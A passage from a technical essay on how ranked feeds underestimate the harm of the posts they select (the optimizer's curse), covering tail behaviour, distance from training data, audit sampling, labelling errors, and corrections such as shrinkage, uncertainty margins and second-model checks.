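Light tails don't rule out damage from selection either. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, the true reward of the best of n samples followed the curve d(α − βd), where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy. This curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and then falls. Larger reward models had a smaller β. The paper attributes the β term mainly to extremal Goodhart, as the samples move outside the reward model's training data. It could also be true, as Kwa and colleagues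 suggest, that the errors depended on true utility, because outputs that exploit the reward model may have features that people dislike.

### Items unlike the training data

A reward model might learn that longer answers are better because that holds throughout its training data, as *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* illustrates. Selection then favours longer answers even past the point where length adds quality. A harm model can fail in the same way when it relies on a feature that marks ordinary posts as safe.

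Rankers are prone to this because viewers can report only the posts they saw, so a model trained on reports learns from past selections but has to score the whole pool. *DUET* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes this gap between training data and scored items at Kuaishou, a Chinese video platform. An early stage of its recommender has to score 4,500 candidates and keep 600, from which later stages choose the few that a user sees. Only the displayed items have recorded responses. The paper is about clicks, but a harm model trained on viewers' reports has the same gap.

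Past filtering can bias the model as well as leave it short of data. Suppose a topic has 500 posts with a harm of 0.1 and 500 with a harm of 0.9. An existing filter lets through 90% of the mild posts and 10% of the harmful ones, so viewers see 450 mild posts and 50 harmful ones, with an average harm of 0.18. A new model trained on these posts will estimate the topic's harm at 0.18, but the average across all 1,000 posts is 0.50. The estimate is correct as long as the old filter stays in place. If engineers remove the filter because the new model seems to make it unnecessary, the model will underestimate the topic's average harm by 0.32.

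The new model's recommendations then determine the next round of data. *A Non-Parametric Choice Model That Learns How Users Choose Between Recommended Options* (2025) describes how earlier recommendations affect users' behaviour and the logs, leading later models to recommend similar items. An item's record depends on how often the system displayed it and which alternatives appeared beside it. A post that drew few reports may have had few viewers, or viewers who liked it.

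Xiao and colleagues train two models together, and each supplies labels for the other on items that nobody saw. This can correct some mistakes that only one model makes. But neither model has data on what happens when people see those items, so both can miss a harm that is absent from the recorded data.

Severe harms are often rare and unfamiliar. Facebook's *A Further Update on New Zealand Terrorist Attack* (2019) explained that the video of the March 2019 attack had not triggered the company's automatic detection. Its systems needed many thousands of examples to learn to detect a type of content, and Facebook had enough examples of nudity and terrorist propaganda but few of this kind of event.

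A recommender can also create unfamiliar conditions by changing its users. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a user whose tastes drift towards whatever they have already watched. They chose the recommender's settings using a measure that overstated tenfold how strongly the user's own taste limited this drift. The measure had a correlation of 0.8 with the true goal across the settings tested. Yet out of 100,000 settings, the one that scored highest on the measure had a predicted value of 61,099 and a true value of 986. The best setting by the true goal reached 56,539. They say this simple simulation isn't compelling evidence about real systems, but it shows how a test on fixed data can miss a harm that develops during use.

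### Signs in the error distribution

To look for rare severe misses, an auditor should calculate the missed harm, h − ĥ, for each labelled item and check how much of the total comes from a few items. If errors are normally distributed, the 1% of items with the largest underestimates account for 6.7% of all missed harm. In the example, 0.01% of the posts account for all of it.

The average excess over a threshold helps identify the type of tail. The auditor picks a threshold, takes every item whose missed harm exceeds it, and averages the excess. As the threshold rises, this average falls for normal errors, stays the same for exponential ones, and grows in proportion to the threshold for a power law. If items with missed harm above 10 exceed 10 by 8 on average, and items above 100 exceed 100 by 80, the tail resembles a power law.

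Kwa and colleagues used plots against normal and exponential distributions, along with the Hill estimator, which averages ln(x/x₀) over all values x above a cut-off x₀. For a power law in which the chance of exceeding x falls as x^(−a), the result is close to 1/a. The auditor repeats the calculation at different cut-offs and checks whether the result settles at one value. If the result never settles, as with Starling's scores for the Llama responses, the estimator gives no evidence of a power law.

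These tests can miss danger when harm has a maximum. The harm in the example never exceeds 1,000, so its tail is technically light, and the missed harm takes a single value, which no test of tail shape would detect. The danger depends on whether the harm from a few missed items could outweigh the engagement gained from all the others.

Finding no missed severe posts in a random sample is weak evidence that none exist, since 1,000 random posts from the example would include one only about one time in ten. The 1,000 posts that the system shows include 3.7 missed severe posts on average. An auditor should therefore look closely at posts with high predicted engagement and low estimated harm. The earlier check, whether the average of e − λh falls as selection tightens, works here only if the labelled items include enough severe cases.

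### Distance from the training data

Unfamiliar items are easier to check for than rare severe harms, because the auditor doesn't need to know the items' true harm. For each item, the auditor finds the most similar labelled items in the harm model's training data and measures their distance from it, using the same features as the model. The auditor then compares the typical distance for random candidates, the top 10% of the ranking and the top 1%. If the distance grows towards the top, the ranker is selecting items for which the harm model has less evidence.

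In a linear model, random error grows with this distance. Let D be an item's distance from the centre of the training data, scaled by the spread of each feature and adjusted for correlations between features. With n training items, the variance of the model's fitted value is approximately proportional to (1 + D²)/n. With 100 features, a typical training item has a D² of about 100. An item with a D² of 900 has about nine times the variance, and so about three times the random error from fitting the model. The formula assumes that the linear relationship still holds at that distance, and the real error can be much larger if it doesn't.

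The auditor can also train a separate classifier to distinguish the ranker's selected items from the harm model's training items, using equal numbers of each and testing it on held-out items. If accuracy is near 50%, the classifier found no difference between the groups. High accuracy means the groups differ, and the selected items that the classifier identifies most confidently are good candidates for labelling. Some differences, such as upload date, may have nothing to do with harm, so the auditor needs to check which features the classifier relies on.

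Distance checks can't find every severe miss. A post with dangerous medical advice may use the same words and format as thousands of harmless health posts and come from the same type of account. It would then be close to the training data and have a low harm estimate. The auditor would learn of the error only by labelling that post or observing the harm.

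## Measuring the underestimate in a running system

An auditor measures the underestimate by labelling a sample of the shown items for harm and comparing the labels with the ranker's estimates. This sample alone can't separate ordinary bias from the effect of selection, so the audit also needs a sample from all the candidates.

### The audit procedure

1. For a random share of requests, log every candidate's predicted engagement, harm estimate and score at the moment of selection, and whether the system showed it. An estimate recalculated a week later may already reflect reports of harm that the ranker missed.
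2. Draw one random sample from the logged candidates and another from the items shown. Spread both over several weeks, because errors shared by all the posts about one event could otherwise dominate the result. A post shown to 1,000 viewers counts as 1,000 selections, so it should have 1,000 chances of entering the sample.
3. Shuffle the samples together and label each item's harm. Labellers shouldn't see the harm estimate or the score, or know which sample an item came from, since a low estimate could make them look less closely.
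4. In each sample, subtract the average harm estimate from the average labelled harm. Both have to be on the same scale. If the labels are yes or no, for example, the estimate has to be a probability.
5. Divide the candidates into bands by score and repeat the subtraction in each band.
6. Repeat step 5 separately for each language, topic and level of predicted engagement that has enough labels.

Large platforms already collect part of this evidence. They estimate prevalence, the share of views that go to content that violates a policy, by labelling a sample of what people saw. Facebook (2021) called prevalence its most important metric, because its proactive detection rate did not show what its systems missed. *Operationalizing content moderation “accuracy” in the Digital Services Act* (2023) lists only Facebook, YouTube and Snap as publishing their prevalence estimates. Dobi, Manickavasagam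 and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe a system that has measured prevalence daily at Pinterest for over a year.

Pinterest's system samples only from content viewed at least once that day, so posts that the ranker never showed can't enter the sample. Prevalence therefore measures how much harmful content reached viewers, but not how much the ranker predicted or whether its estimates were also too low for the candidates it rejected.

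### Reading the result

If the estimates are too low by the same amount in both samples, the harm model has ordinary bias. If the gap grows with the score, selection is probably responsible. The table shows what an auditor would find in the base case with λ = 1, where all three spreads equal 1 and the system shows the top 1%. The gap equals labelled harm minus estimated harm, and is negative when the model overestimates harm.

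| Score band | Gap from random error only | Gap from a constant bias of 0.5 only | Gap from both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom 50% | −0.46 | 0.50 | 0.04 |
| Next 40% | 0.32 | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| Next 9% | 0.95 | 0.50 | 1.45 |
| Top 1%, shown | 1.54 | 0.50 | 2.04 |
| All candidates | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

When both errors are present, the gap is 2.04 among the items shown and 0.50 among all candidates, so selection adds the difference, 1.54. An auditor who labelled only the items shown would find the gap of 2.04 but couldn't tell how much of it came from the harm model.

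The gap can also grow with the score because bias differs between groups, such as languages, or because errors depend on engagement. Step 6 reveals both causes. If language bias is the whole cause, the gap within each language will be the same in every score band.

The auditor can also use the candidate sample to calculate σ, the standard deviation of the estimate minus the label, and then compare the gap predicted by λσ²i/s with the measured gap. A measured gap well above the prediction suggests that the errors vary by group or engagement, or that a few severe misses account for much of the harm.

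### How many labels the audit needs

When harm is rare, most labels go to harmless items. Suppose the harm estimates average 0.10% in both samples. The labels should show that 0.10% of the candidates are harmful, as estimated, but 0.15% of the items shown. For prevalences p₁ and p₂, the number of labels needed in each sample is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

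The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% when the prevalences are equal, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference when it is real. For prevalences of 0.10% and 0.15%, n is about 78,000. Labeling that many items from each group would find about 78 harmful items among the candidates and 118 among the items shown.

| Prevalences to tell apart | Labels per sample |
|---|---|
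| 0.10% and 0.11% | 1,650,000 |
| 0.10% and 0.15% | 78,000 |
| 0.10% and 0.20% | 23,500 |
| 1.0% and 1.5% | 7,700 |
| 10% and 15% | 680 |

Measuring the underestimate takes many labels mainly because measurable harm is rare. In the base case, where every item has some measurable harm and the gap is 1.54 error standard deviations, fewer than ten exact labels per sample would be enough to detect the gap.

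A test that uses only the items shown needs fewer labels. Their average estimate can be calculated exactly from the log, so if it is 0.10% and the true average is 0.15%, detecting the difference takes about 36,000 labels. This test can show that the system underestimates harm in those items, but not why. Testing each score band separately requires more labels, because each band needs enough of its own.

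Meta's *Prevalence metric* gives 18 to 20 views in every 10,000, with 95% confidence, as an example of a published range for adult nudity and sexual activity. A simple random sample would need about 730,000 views for a range that narrow. Meta reduces the uncertainty by sampling more heavily in the parts of Facebook where people see more violations.

### Sampling likely harms more often

An auditor can use the same method within each sample. Suppose that 0.10% of items are harmful, and that a risk score flags 2% of items, which include 80% of the harmful ones. Then 4% of the flagged items are harmful, compared with 0.02% of the rest. The best allocation assigns about 22% of the labels to flagged items. When computing the average, the auditor then weights each of those labels by 0.09 and each of the others by about 1.25 to restore the true proportions.

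If the same risk score works equally well in the sample with 0.15% prevalence, the audit needs about 25,000 labels per sample instead of 78,000. At 0.10% prevalence, a random sample of 25,000 items would contain about 25 harmful ones, while the weighted sample contains about 224. Only four of those 224 come from the low-risk group, but they represent a fifth of all the harm, so most of the remaining uncertainty is about that group.

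Pinterest draws each item with a probability proportional to

views × (risk score + a small constant)

The constant gives even the lowest-scoring items some chance of selection, and new items without a score receive the day's median score. Each label counts in inverse proportion to the item's chance of being drawn. According to Dobi and colleagues, an outdated risk score therefore widens the confidence interval but doesn't bias the estimate. Very uneven weights also reduce precision. In their simulations, raising the risk score to a power between 0.5 and 2 worked well, but precision fell sharply at higher powers.

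The ranker's own harm estimate is a poor risk score for this audit, because items with high estimates seldom appear in the feed and the important misses have low estimates. The ten severe posts that the detector missed in the earlier example all had an estimate of zero, so weighting by that estimate would make them less likely to be sampled. Weighting by the score of a second classifier trained on different data would find more of them, as would weighting by predicted engagement if severe posts attract more engagement.

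### When the labels are wrong

Pinterest now uses a language model to label its samples, which costs less than a tenth as much as human review according to Dobi and colleagues. At low prevalence, even rare labelling mistakes can swamp the result. If the labeller catches a share r of harmful items and wrongly flags a share f of harmless ones, the measured prevalence is

r × p + f × (1 − p)

With p = 0.10%, r = 90% and f = 0.10%, the share of items flagged is 0.19%, and about half of those items are harmless. A perfectly accurate harm model would therefore appear to underestimate harm by almost half.

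Subtracting one sample from the other removes this false gap if the labeller makes mistakes at the same rates in both. The mistakes still add noise and slightly shrink the real difference, so telling 0.10% from 0.15% would take about 165,000 labels per sample. The error rates may also differ between the samples. Pinterest's experts usually find that wrongly flagged items are borderline cases, so a feed with more borderline posts than the candidate pool would show a spurious effect of selection. Dobi and colleagues estimate r and f from a validation sample drawn the same way as the main one. When f exceeds about a tenth of the measured prevalence, they correct the prevalence to (measured prevalence − f) / (r − f).

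Larger samples and constant error rates don't help if the labeller and the harm model overlook the same harms. Suppose the labeller recognises all 90 severe posts that the harm model flagged and none of the ten it missed. The labeller's recall over all severe posts is 90%. But the only severe posts the ranker shows are from the missed ten, so the labeller's recall on the severe posts people see is zero, and the audit finds no underestimate. RankAid's evaluation could have had the same problem, since one language model supplied both the risk estimates and the labels.

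Experts can check for this by labelling some of the items shown that have low harm estimates, without seeing the labeller's answers. *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest* (2026) describes a set of items labelled by specialists, which the company uses to compare language models and monitor its prevalence figures. Such a set is useful here only if it includes the kinds of harm that the ranker's model misses.

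User reports miss different harms. VentureBeat's *Pinterest details the AI that powers its content moderation* repeats Pinterest's claim that reports of policy violations per impression fell by 52% after the company introduced new detection models in autumn 2019. The drop may well reflect less harm, but Dobi and colleagues found only a weak correlation between prevalence and confirmed reports at Pinterest, partly because some users don't report harmful content they went looking for.

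Reports can also fall because the people who file them leave. Suppose 100,000 people each see one harmful post. Ten percent of the 10,000 most sensitive people report it, as do 1% of the other 90,000, for a total of 1,900 reports. If half the sensitive group then leaves, the remaining 95,000 people file 1,400 reports. Reports per harmful view fall by 22%, although each person who stays sees as much harm as before. A harm model retrained on the new reports would lower its estimates, and its predictions would still match the reports.

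### Why reused data hide the gap

An audit also fails if it checks the estimates against the data that produced them. Suppose 1,000 posts each have a true report rate of 1% of views, and each has been viewed 200 times. By chance, about 134 of them have no reports yet, so a ranker that relies on these records will estimate zero harm for them. Checking those estimates against the same 200 views will show no error, since both figures are zero. Yet over the next 200 views of each post, those 134 posts will draw about 268 reports in total.

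The same thing happens when engineers tune a selection rule on logged outcomes and then judge it on the same outcomes. Li (2026), in *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?*, tested whether standard statistical methods can correct the resulting error. The rules tested give a treatment, such as a marketing offer, to a fixed share of people with the highest scores, much as a feed shows the highest-scoring posts. The benchmark uses five datasets: one synthetic, one that combines data on real people with simulated outcomes, and three from randomised trials, two of them in marketing. Six further simulations reuse the data on real people from the second dataset.

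The test of the optimizer's curse used a doubly robust estimator, which predicts each outcome with a model. It then corrects the predictions using recorded outcomes, giving more weight to actions that the old policy rarely took. When the same data were used to learn the rule and estimate its value, the estimate was 23.6% too high on the synthetic dataset and 6.9% too high on the one with simulated outcomes. It was not materially too high on the three trial datasets.

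Cross-fitting, a common remedy, predicts each person's outcome using only data from other people. Here it made the overstatement 16% to 36% larger in all eight settings where the true values were known. Suppose the rule selects someone whose true outcome is 1 but whose recorded outcome was 2 by luck. A model trained on that record might predict 1.8, while a model trained only on other people predicts 1. If the old policy took this action half the time, the correction adds twice the difference between the recorded outcome and the prediction. The estimate is then 1.8 + 2 × 0.2 = 2.2 without cross-fitting and 1 + 2 × 1 = 3 with it. The cross-fitted prediction is more accurate, but the correction adds back more of the luck that led the rule to select this person.

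Learning the rule on one part of the data and evaluating it on another reduced the bias by 58% to 92%. The result measures how well the learning method performs, which can differ from the value of the particular rule learned from all the data. According to Li, this split isn't needed if the rule was trained on a sample independent of the evaluation data. An audit of a deployed ranker can therefore skip the split by using labels collected after training and tuning ended.

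The benchmark used artificial logs, and seven of its eight settings share one set of people. None of the rules had a harm penalty, so the percentages don't carry over to a feed. But the reason cross-fitting failed applies wherever a rule has already selected for lucky outcomes.

Li's results also limit what a platform can learn from old logs about a new harm weight. For the policies that followed their scores most closely, an estimator that only reweights the data was off by more than 10% in 8% of cases when the old policy used scores from the rule being tested, and in 32% when its scores were unrelated to that rule. Across all policies, estimating the old policy's action probabilities raised the failure rate from 6.3% to between 37% and 63%, but it hardly affected the doubly robust estimator. A platform that plans to test harm weights on past data should randomise a small part of its feed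 and record the probability of showing each item.

### Correcting an estimate without new labels

A team that tries several harm weights and keeps the version with the least measured harm creates a second optimizer's curse in its own test results. Simulations by Berman and colleagues give some guidance on when to correct the winning version's result. In their basic case, they compare two versions on 20 to 100 people in total. They express the true difference between versions in standard deviations of individual outcomes.

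| Aim | No true difference | Difference of 0.2 to 0.5 | Difference of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast the chosen version with little bias | Cross-fitting | Cross-fitting | No correction |
| Choose the better version | Either choice is equally good | No correction | No correction |

To cross-fit here, the team picks a winner on one half of the data and measures it on the other half, then swaps the halves and averages the two results. This differs from the remedy that failed in Li's benchmark because it splits the data for the choice as well as the measurement.

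Choosing with half the data leads to more mistakes. With 50 people per version and a true difference of 0.2, the team picks the worse version 16% of the time when it uses all the data and 24% of the time when it uses half. The team should therefore choose with all the data and use the corrected figure only as a forecast. Berman and colleagues reached similar conclusions in a simulation based on tests from the Optimizely platform with up to ten versions. Cross-fitting again gave the least biased forecasts, although Bayesian shrinkage had the smallest mean squared error.

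A formula can sometimes replace the splitting. Iyengar, Lam and Wang (2023), in *Optimizer's Information Criterion*, consider a decision whose settings minimise the average cost over n data points. Each point pulls the settings in a direction that lowers its own cost, so the average cost on those points is usually too low. In the simplest case, with no constraints, the amount to add back is approximately

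trace(H⁻¹J) / n

H is the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss with respect to the parameters. It measures how sharply the average loss rises as the parameters move away from their fitted values. J is the average outer product of each data point's loss gradient with itself, and it measures how large those individual gradients are at the fitted values.

For example, suppose a team picks a single harm estimate for a group of posts by minimising the average squared error on 100 labelled posts whose harm has a variance of 1. The best choice is the mean harm of those 100 posts, which has an expected squared error of 0.99 on them and 1.01 on new posts. Here H is 2 and J is 4, so the formula gives (4/2)/100 = 0.02, which is exactly the difference between the two errors.

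In a portfolio problem with 40 assets and 100 data points, the uncorrected average understated the true cost and five-fold cross-validation overstated it. The criterion was accurate enough to identify the best setting. It performed about as well as leaving out one data point at a time, which requires solving the problem 100 more times.

The formula requires losses that change smoothly with the settings. A ranked feed can fail this requirement, because a small change in a weight may swap two posts and change the harm abruptly. The criterion is therefore better suited to tuning a harm model than to checking which posts a ranker selects. Iyengar and colleagues also assume that the recorded losses are right, so the correction can't account for harm missing from the labels.

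### Direct evidence from platforms

Researchers have measured similar errors in advertising click predictions and in cost estimates for simulated control tasks, but there is no known published measurement of the optimizer's curse in the harm term of a platform's ranking score. The nearest evidence is from Pinterest. *Calibrate Globally, Measure Everywhere* (Xu, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company estimates the prevalence of content categories in its experiments. The system groups items by model score and uses language-model labels to find the share of each group that belongs to the category across the whole platform. It then applies those shares to the items shown in each experiment.

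One experiment removed items with high scores for either of two unnamed categories. The prevalence of these categories fell by 27.0% and 36.0% according to the score-based estimates, but by 19.4% and 23.5% according to language-model labels for the items shown. Another experiment changed only the icon for hiding and reporting content, so it helps check how much the two methods differ by chance. Each gap in the table is the labelled prevalence minus the score-based estimate, in percentage points.

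| Experiment | Category | Gap in control group | Gap in treatment group | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-scoring items removed | First | −0.20 | +0.13 | +0.33 |
| High-scoring items removed | Second | −0.04 | +0.14 | +0.18 |
| Icon changed | First | +0.05 | −0.09 | −0.14 |
| Icon changed | Second | −0.07 | +0.05 | +0.12 |

In the filtering experiment, the estimates went from slightly too high to too low for both categories, as we would expect from the optimizer's curse. This may be because the recommender replaced the removed items with similar ones that had lower scores. But the icon experiment, which involved no selection on the score, produced changes of 0.12 and 0.14, so chance could explain much of the effect. The score-based estimate for the second category after filtering, 0.87%, is below the printed 95% interval for the labelled estimate, 0.91% to 1.11%, although Xu and colleagues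 say that all the score-based estimates fall within these intervals.

The experiment used a filter instead of a weighted penalty, and the paper doesn't describe either category as harmful. The score-based system learned from the same kind of language-model labels used as the reference, so neither figure would include any harm that those labels consistently miss.

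## Correcting the harm estimate and the ranking rule

A team that finds it has underestimated harm among the items shown can apply shrinkage to the harm estimates, add a safety margin to them, check them with a second model, or make the ranker less selective. Some of these corrections only improve the forecast, while others also change which items people see.

### Estimating how much to shrink

Shrinkage keeps the fraction k = τ²/(τ² + σ²) of an estimate's distance from the average of comparable items. The spread of true harm, τ, can't be observed directly, but the variance of the estimates is τ² + σ², so a team that knows the error spread σ can subtract σ² to get τ². Berman and colleagues use this method in their simulations and set τ² to zero when the result is negative.

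The method needs many items. The first worked example had two posts, each with a true harm of 0.5 and an estimate of 0.4 or 0.6. If the team estimates τ from those two posts alone, shrinkage raises the average estimate of the chosen post only from 0.45 to 0.475. When both estimates are 0.4, their average is also 0.4, so shrinkage has no effect. With thousands of such posts, the team would see that the estimates vary no more than the noise does, set k to zero and give every post the correct estimate of 0.5. Berman and colleagues also warn that shrinkage can go too far when one option is much better than the rest. For example, a harmless post on a generally harmful topic would get too high a harm estimate.

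This formula assumes that true harm is normally distributed. *SAGE* describes it as a special case of Tweedie's formula, which drops that assumption and requires only that the errors be normal:

m = ĥ + σ² × (slope of ln f at ĥ)

Here m is the item's expected true harm and f is the density of harm estimates across the candidates. At the low end, candidates usually become more common as ĥ increases, so the slope is positive and the formula raises the estimate. Suppose σ is 0.5 and estimates near 1.1 are 50% more common than estimates near 0.9. The slope is ln(1.5)/0.2, or about 2, and an estimate of 1.0 becomes 1.5. But the ranker favours the lowest estimates, where there may be too few candidates to measure the slope well.

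### Training the harm model twice

Both formulas need a value for σ. *Calibration Matters* (Fan, Si and Zhang, 2022) estimates it by training the same model twice and measuring how much the two versions' predictions differ. The paper studies companies that buy ad slots for many advertisers. Such a company picks the ads with the highest predicted click rates and bases its bids on those predictions. The chosen ads therefore tend to get fewer clicks than predicted, and the company may overcharge the advertisers.

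The study concerns clicks that a model overestimates, and none of its experiments involves harm, so applying the method to a harm term is an inference. Shrinkage lowers high estimates and raises low ones, so the same calculation should work when a system picks low predictions instead of high ones.

For a model that predicts the probability of a harmful event, the steps would be as follows.

1. Train the harm model as usual.
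2. Train it again. If training always gives the same result from the same data, as in logistic regression, use a random resample of the data. For a neural network, keep the data and change the random starting values and the order of the examples.
3. Run both versions on a large sample of recent candidates, which need no labels. Convert each predicted probability p to a logit, ln(p/(1 − p)).
4. Subtract each version's average logit from all its logits. Then, for each item, square the difference between the two versions and halve it. The average over all items is the estimate of σ².
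5. Divide this figure by the variance of the first version's logits, and subtract the result from 1 to get k.
6. Multiply each of the first version's logits by k, add (1 − k) times its average logit, and convert the result back to a probability.

Suppose the first version's logits have an average of −4 and a variance of 1, and the disagreement in step 4 is 0.2. Then k is 0.8.

| Original estimate | Logit | Shrunk logit | Shrunk estimate |
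|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | −6 | −5.6 | 0.37% |
| 0.67% | −5 | −4.8 | 0.82% |
| 1.80% | −4 | −4.0 | 1.80% |
| 11.9% | −2 | −2.4 | 8.3% |

Fan and colleagues first tested the method on simulated clicks. They made clicks rarer among the candidates (27.7%) than in the training data (72.3%), because real models train on ads that earlier models selected. Among the top 2% of candidates, the uncorrected model predicted 8.55% more clicks than occurred. After the correction, the excess averaged 0.06% over 100 runs.

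They then used 15 million records of real advertising data published by Criteo and an open-source recommendation model from Meta. They also combined their method with standard calibration methods, which fit a correction to labelled data. Platt scaling fits a logistic curve that converts the model's output into a probability, and histogram binning replaces each prediction with the average outcome for similar predictions. The table gives the percentage by which predicted clicks exceeded actual clicks, averaged over 40 runs.

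| Calibration method | Top 2%, without variance adjustment | Top 2%, with it | Top 10%, without it | Top 10%, with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.23% | −0.44% | 3.94% | −0.47% |
| Platt scaling | 1.60% | 0.86% | 1.80% | 0.91% |
| Histogram binning | 2.18% | 1.44% | 1.87% | 0.98% |

A team with labelled data should apply Platt scaling before the variance adjustment. The adjustment alone has the smallest average error over 40 runs, but a platform deploys only one model. The standard errors in the paper imply a standard deviation across runs of about 2.9 percentage points with the adjustment alone and 0.8 with both. A typical run was therefore off by about 2.9 points with the adjustment alone and 1.1 with both.

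To combine Platt scaling with shrinkage, Fan and colleagues calculate k once on the candidates and once on unlabelled data that resembles the training set, then shrink by the ratio of the two values. Platt scaling has already corrected part of the problem for data like the training set, so using the full k would correct that part twice.

The method doubles the computation needed for training but adds none when serving each request. A third training run improved the results slightly.

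The main weakness of retraining is that it reveals only part of the error, because both versions of the model lack the same information. This makes k too high, so the system still underestimates harm among the items it shows. Labels from an audit give an estimate of σ that captures more of the error.

Shrunk estimates of rare harms need one more adjustment, even if σ is exactly right. In the example, the true logit still varies around the shrunk logit with a variance of kσ², or 0.16. For a rare event, this makes the average probability about 8% higher than the probability at the shrunk logit, so the shrunk estimate is too low by about that much.

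### When shrinkage changes the feed

Shrinking all the logits by the same fraction doesn't change their order, so a system that ranks by predicted harm alone would make the same choices, but one that also counts engagement may make different ones. With X's weight of 234 on a report, the second post in the example has a larger penalty than the first, by 0.99 before shrinkage and 1.05 after it. If the second post's predicted engagement is 1.0 points higher, it ranks ahead of the first post before shrinkage and behind it afterwards.

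Changing the harm weight λ can't reproduce the effect of shrinking the logits. Shrinking widens the gap between the two safest posts from 0.42 to 0.45 percentage points and narrows the gap between the two riskiest from 10.1 points to 6.5. Changing λ would scale both gaps by the same factor.

Using one k for every post also ignores that some estimates are more accurate than others. Fan and colleagues suggest applying their method separately to each group of data, and Mudd and colleagues give each product experiment its own shrinkage factor. For a harm model, posts might be grouped by language or account age. Separate shrinkage can change which posts have the lowest estimated harm. In the earlier pool of precise and noisy estimates, it doubled the true reduction in harm.

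### Adding an uncertainty margin

An uncertainty margin raises each harm estimate in proportion to its error spread. The ranker then uses

S = e − λ(ĥ + cσ)

where c sets the size of the margin. *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (2021) describes the equivalent rule for rewards, which subtracts a penalty from each option's measured reward. The penalty shrinks as the number of observations grows, so an option that did well in a few lucky trials doesn't automatically beat one with a long record.

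A margin always raises the harm estimate, while shrinkage moves it toward the group mean. Suppose a group of posts has a mean harm of 2 and τ = 1, and one post has an estimate of 4 with σ = 2. Shrinkage keeps a fifth of the distance from the mean and gives 2.4, while a margin with c = 1 gives 6. If the estimate were 0 instead, both corrections would raise it, shrinkage to 1.6 and the margin to 2. The two corrections therefore differ most for posts with high but uncertain harm estimates.

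If every item has the same σ, the margin adds the same amount to every estimate and leaves the ranking unchanged. It doesn't fix the forecast either. In the base case with λ = 1, the raw estimates are 1.54 too low for the items shown. A margin with c = 1 reduces that shortfall to 0.54 but makes the estimates 1.00 too high across the catalogue.

Margins change the ranking when σ varies. The next table uses the earlier pool, in which half the candidates have σ = 0.5 and half have σ = 2. The system now shows the 1% with the lowest corrected estimates.

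| Correction | Share of shown items from the noisy half | True harm below the pool average |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9% | 1.08 |
| Margin, c = 1 | 89% | 1.28 |
| Margin, c = 2 | 35% | 1.93 |
| Margin, c = 3 | 6% | 2.14 |
| Shrinkage | Almost none | 2.17 |

A margin of one standard deviation barely helps here, because the worst underestimates in the noisy half are several standard deviations too low. A margin of three standard deviations works almost as well as shrinkage, but a different pool would need a different c. Shrinkage doesn't require choosing c, although it needs good values for the group mean and τ.

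### When caution justifies a margin

Research on learning from fixed data gives only limited support for margins. *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2021) compares rules that lower the estimates for uncertain options, raise them, or leave them unchanged. With properly chosen settings, all three come within a logarithmic factor of the best possible worst-case performance, so a worst-case guarantee is not enough reason to prefer a margin.

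*Pessimistic Off-Policy Optimization for Learning to Rank* (2022) identifies a case where margins do help. Its method ranks whole lists of items by a lower bound on their value. If the logs contain plenty of data on the good items, those items have narrow intervals and the bound lowers their scores only slightly, while it lowers the scores of poorly measured items a lot. The bounds may not help if the estimates are poor everywhere. For a harm term, this means a margin works best when the platform already has good data on many safe and engaging posts.

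A team may also want a margin because severe harm is disproportionately bad. Suppose its penalty for harm is the square of h. For the post with a shrunk estimate of 2.4, the true harm still has a variance of kσ², or 0.8. The expected penalty is 2.4² + 0.8 = 6.56, the same as for a post known to have a harm of 2.56. This justifies adding 0.16 to the shrunk estimate, far less than the 2 that the simple margin adds to the raw estimate.

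Hard limits can justify a larger margin. If the team wants at most a 5% chance that a post exceeds a harm limit, it should compare the limit with 2.4 + 1.64 × √0.8, or about 3.9. In both cases the team shrinks the estimate first, then adds a margin for the remaining uncertainty. Adding the margin to the raw estimate leaves out what the team knows about similar posts. That may still be reasonable for an entirely new kind of content, when the team has no similar posts to average.

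A margin can't protect against harm that the model confidently misses. If two versions of a model both estimate zero harm for a dangerous post, their estimates don't differ, so the measured σ is zero and so is the margin.

### Who pays for the margin

A margin penalizes new authors and poorly covered languages most, because the model has little data on them. Suppose posts from new and established accounts are equally harmful, with a mean of 2 and τ = 1, but σ is 2 for new accounts and 0.5 for established ones. A filter removes every post whose corrected estimate exceeds 3.

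| Value that the filter uses | Removed, established accounts | Removed, new accounts |
|---|---|---|
| True harm, if it were known | 16% | 16% |
| Raw estimate | 19% | 33% |
| Estimate plus margin, c = 1 | 33% | 67% |
| Shrunk estimate | 13% | 1% |

The margin removes two-thirds of the posts from new accounts, most of which are below the limit. Shrinkage removes so few of these posts that most of the harmful ones get through.

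Shrinkage can put new accounts at a disadvantage. When a ranker shows only the posts with the lowest expected harm, a post with a noisy estimate rarely qualifies, because shrinkage keeps its expected harm close to the mean. That is why the half of the earlier pool with noisy estimates almost disappeared from the feed.

The disadvantage can also sustain itself, because posts that the system doesn't show get no reports, so the model never gets the data that would reduce their σ. The size of the margin depends heavily on the amount of data. *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* bases one version of its penalty on Hoeffding's inequality, a bound that holds for any outcome between 0 and 1. At 95% confidence, the bound allows an error of 0.43 in an average over 10 observations and 0.043 over 1,000. Even an error of 0.043 is about four times a report rate of 1%. A penalty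 this large would mostly reflect how much data the platform has on a group and would reflect very little of the group's harm.

A platform can break the cycle by labelling a sample of posts from these groups before many users see them, or by showing a small random share of the posts to some users. Labelling is safer when the possible harm is severe. More data reduces σ, so the filter catches more of the harmful posts from new accounts and removes fewer of the harmless ones.

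### Checking the choice with a second model

Reinforcement learning researchers often use one model to choose an action and another to estimate its value. A team could do this for harm by training models A and B on separate data, ranking posts with A, and reporting B's estimates for the posts A selects. If B's errors are independent of A's, A's choices can't favour posts whose harm B underestimates. If B was also unbiased to begin with, its estimates are right on average for the posts shown.

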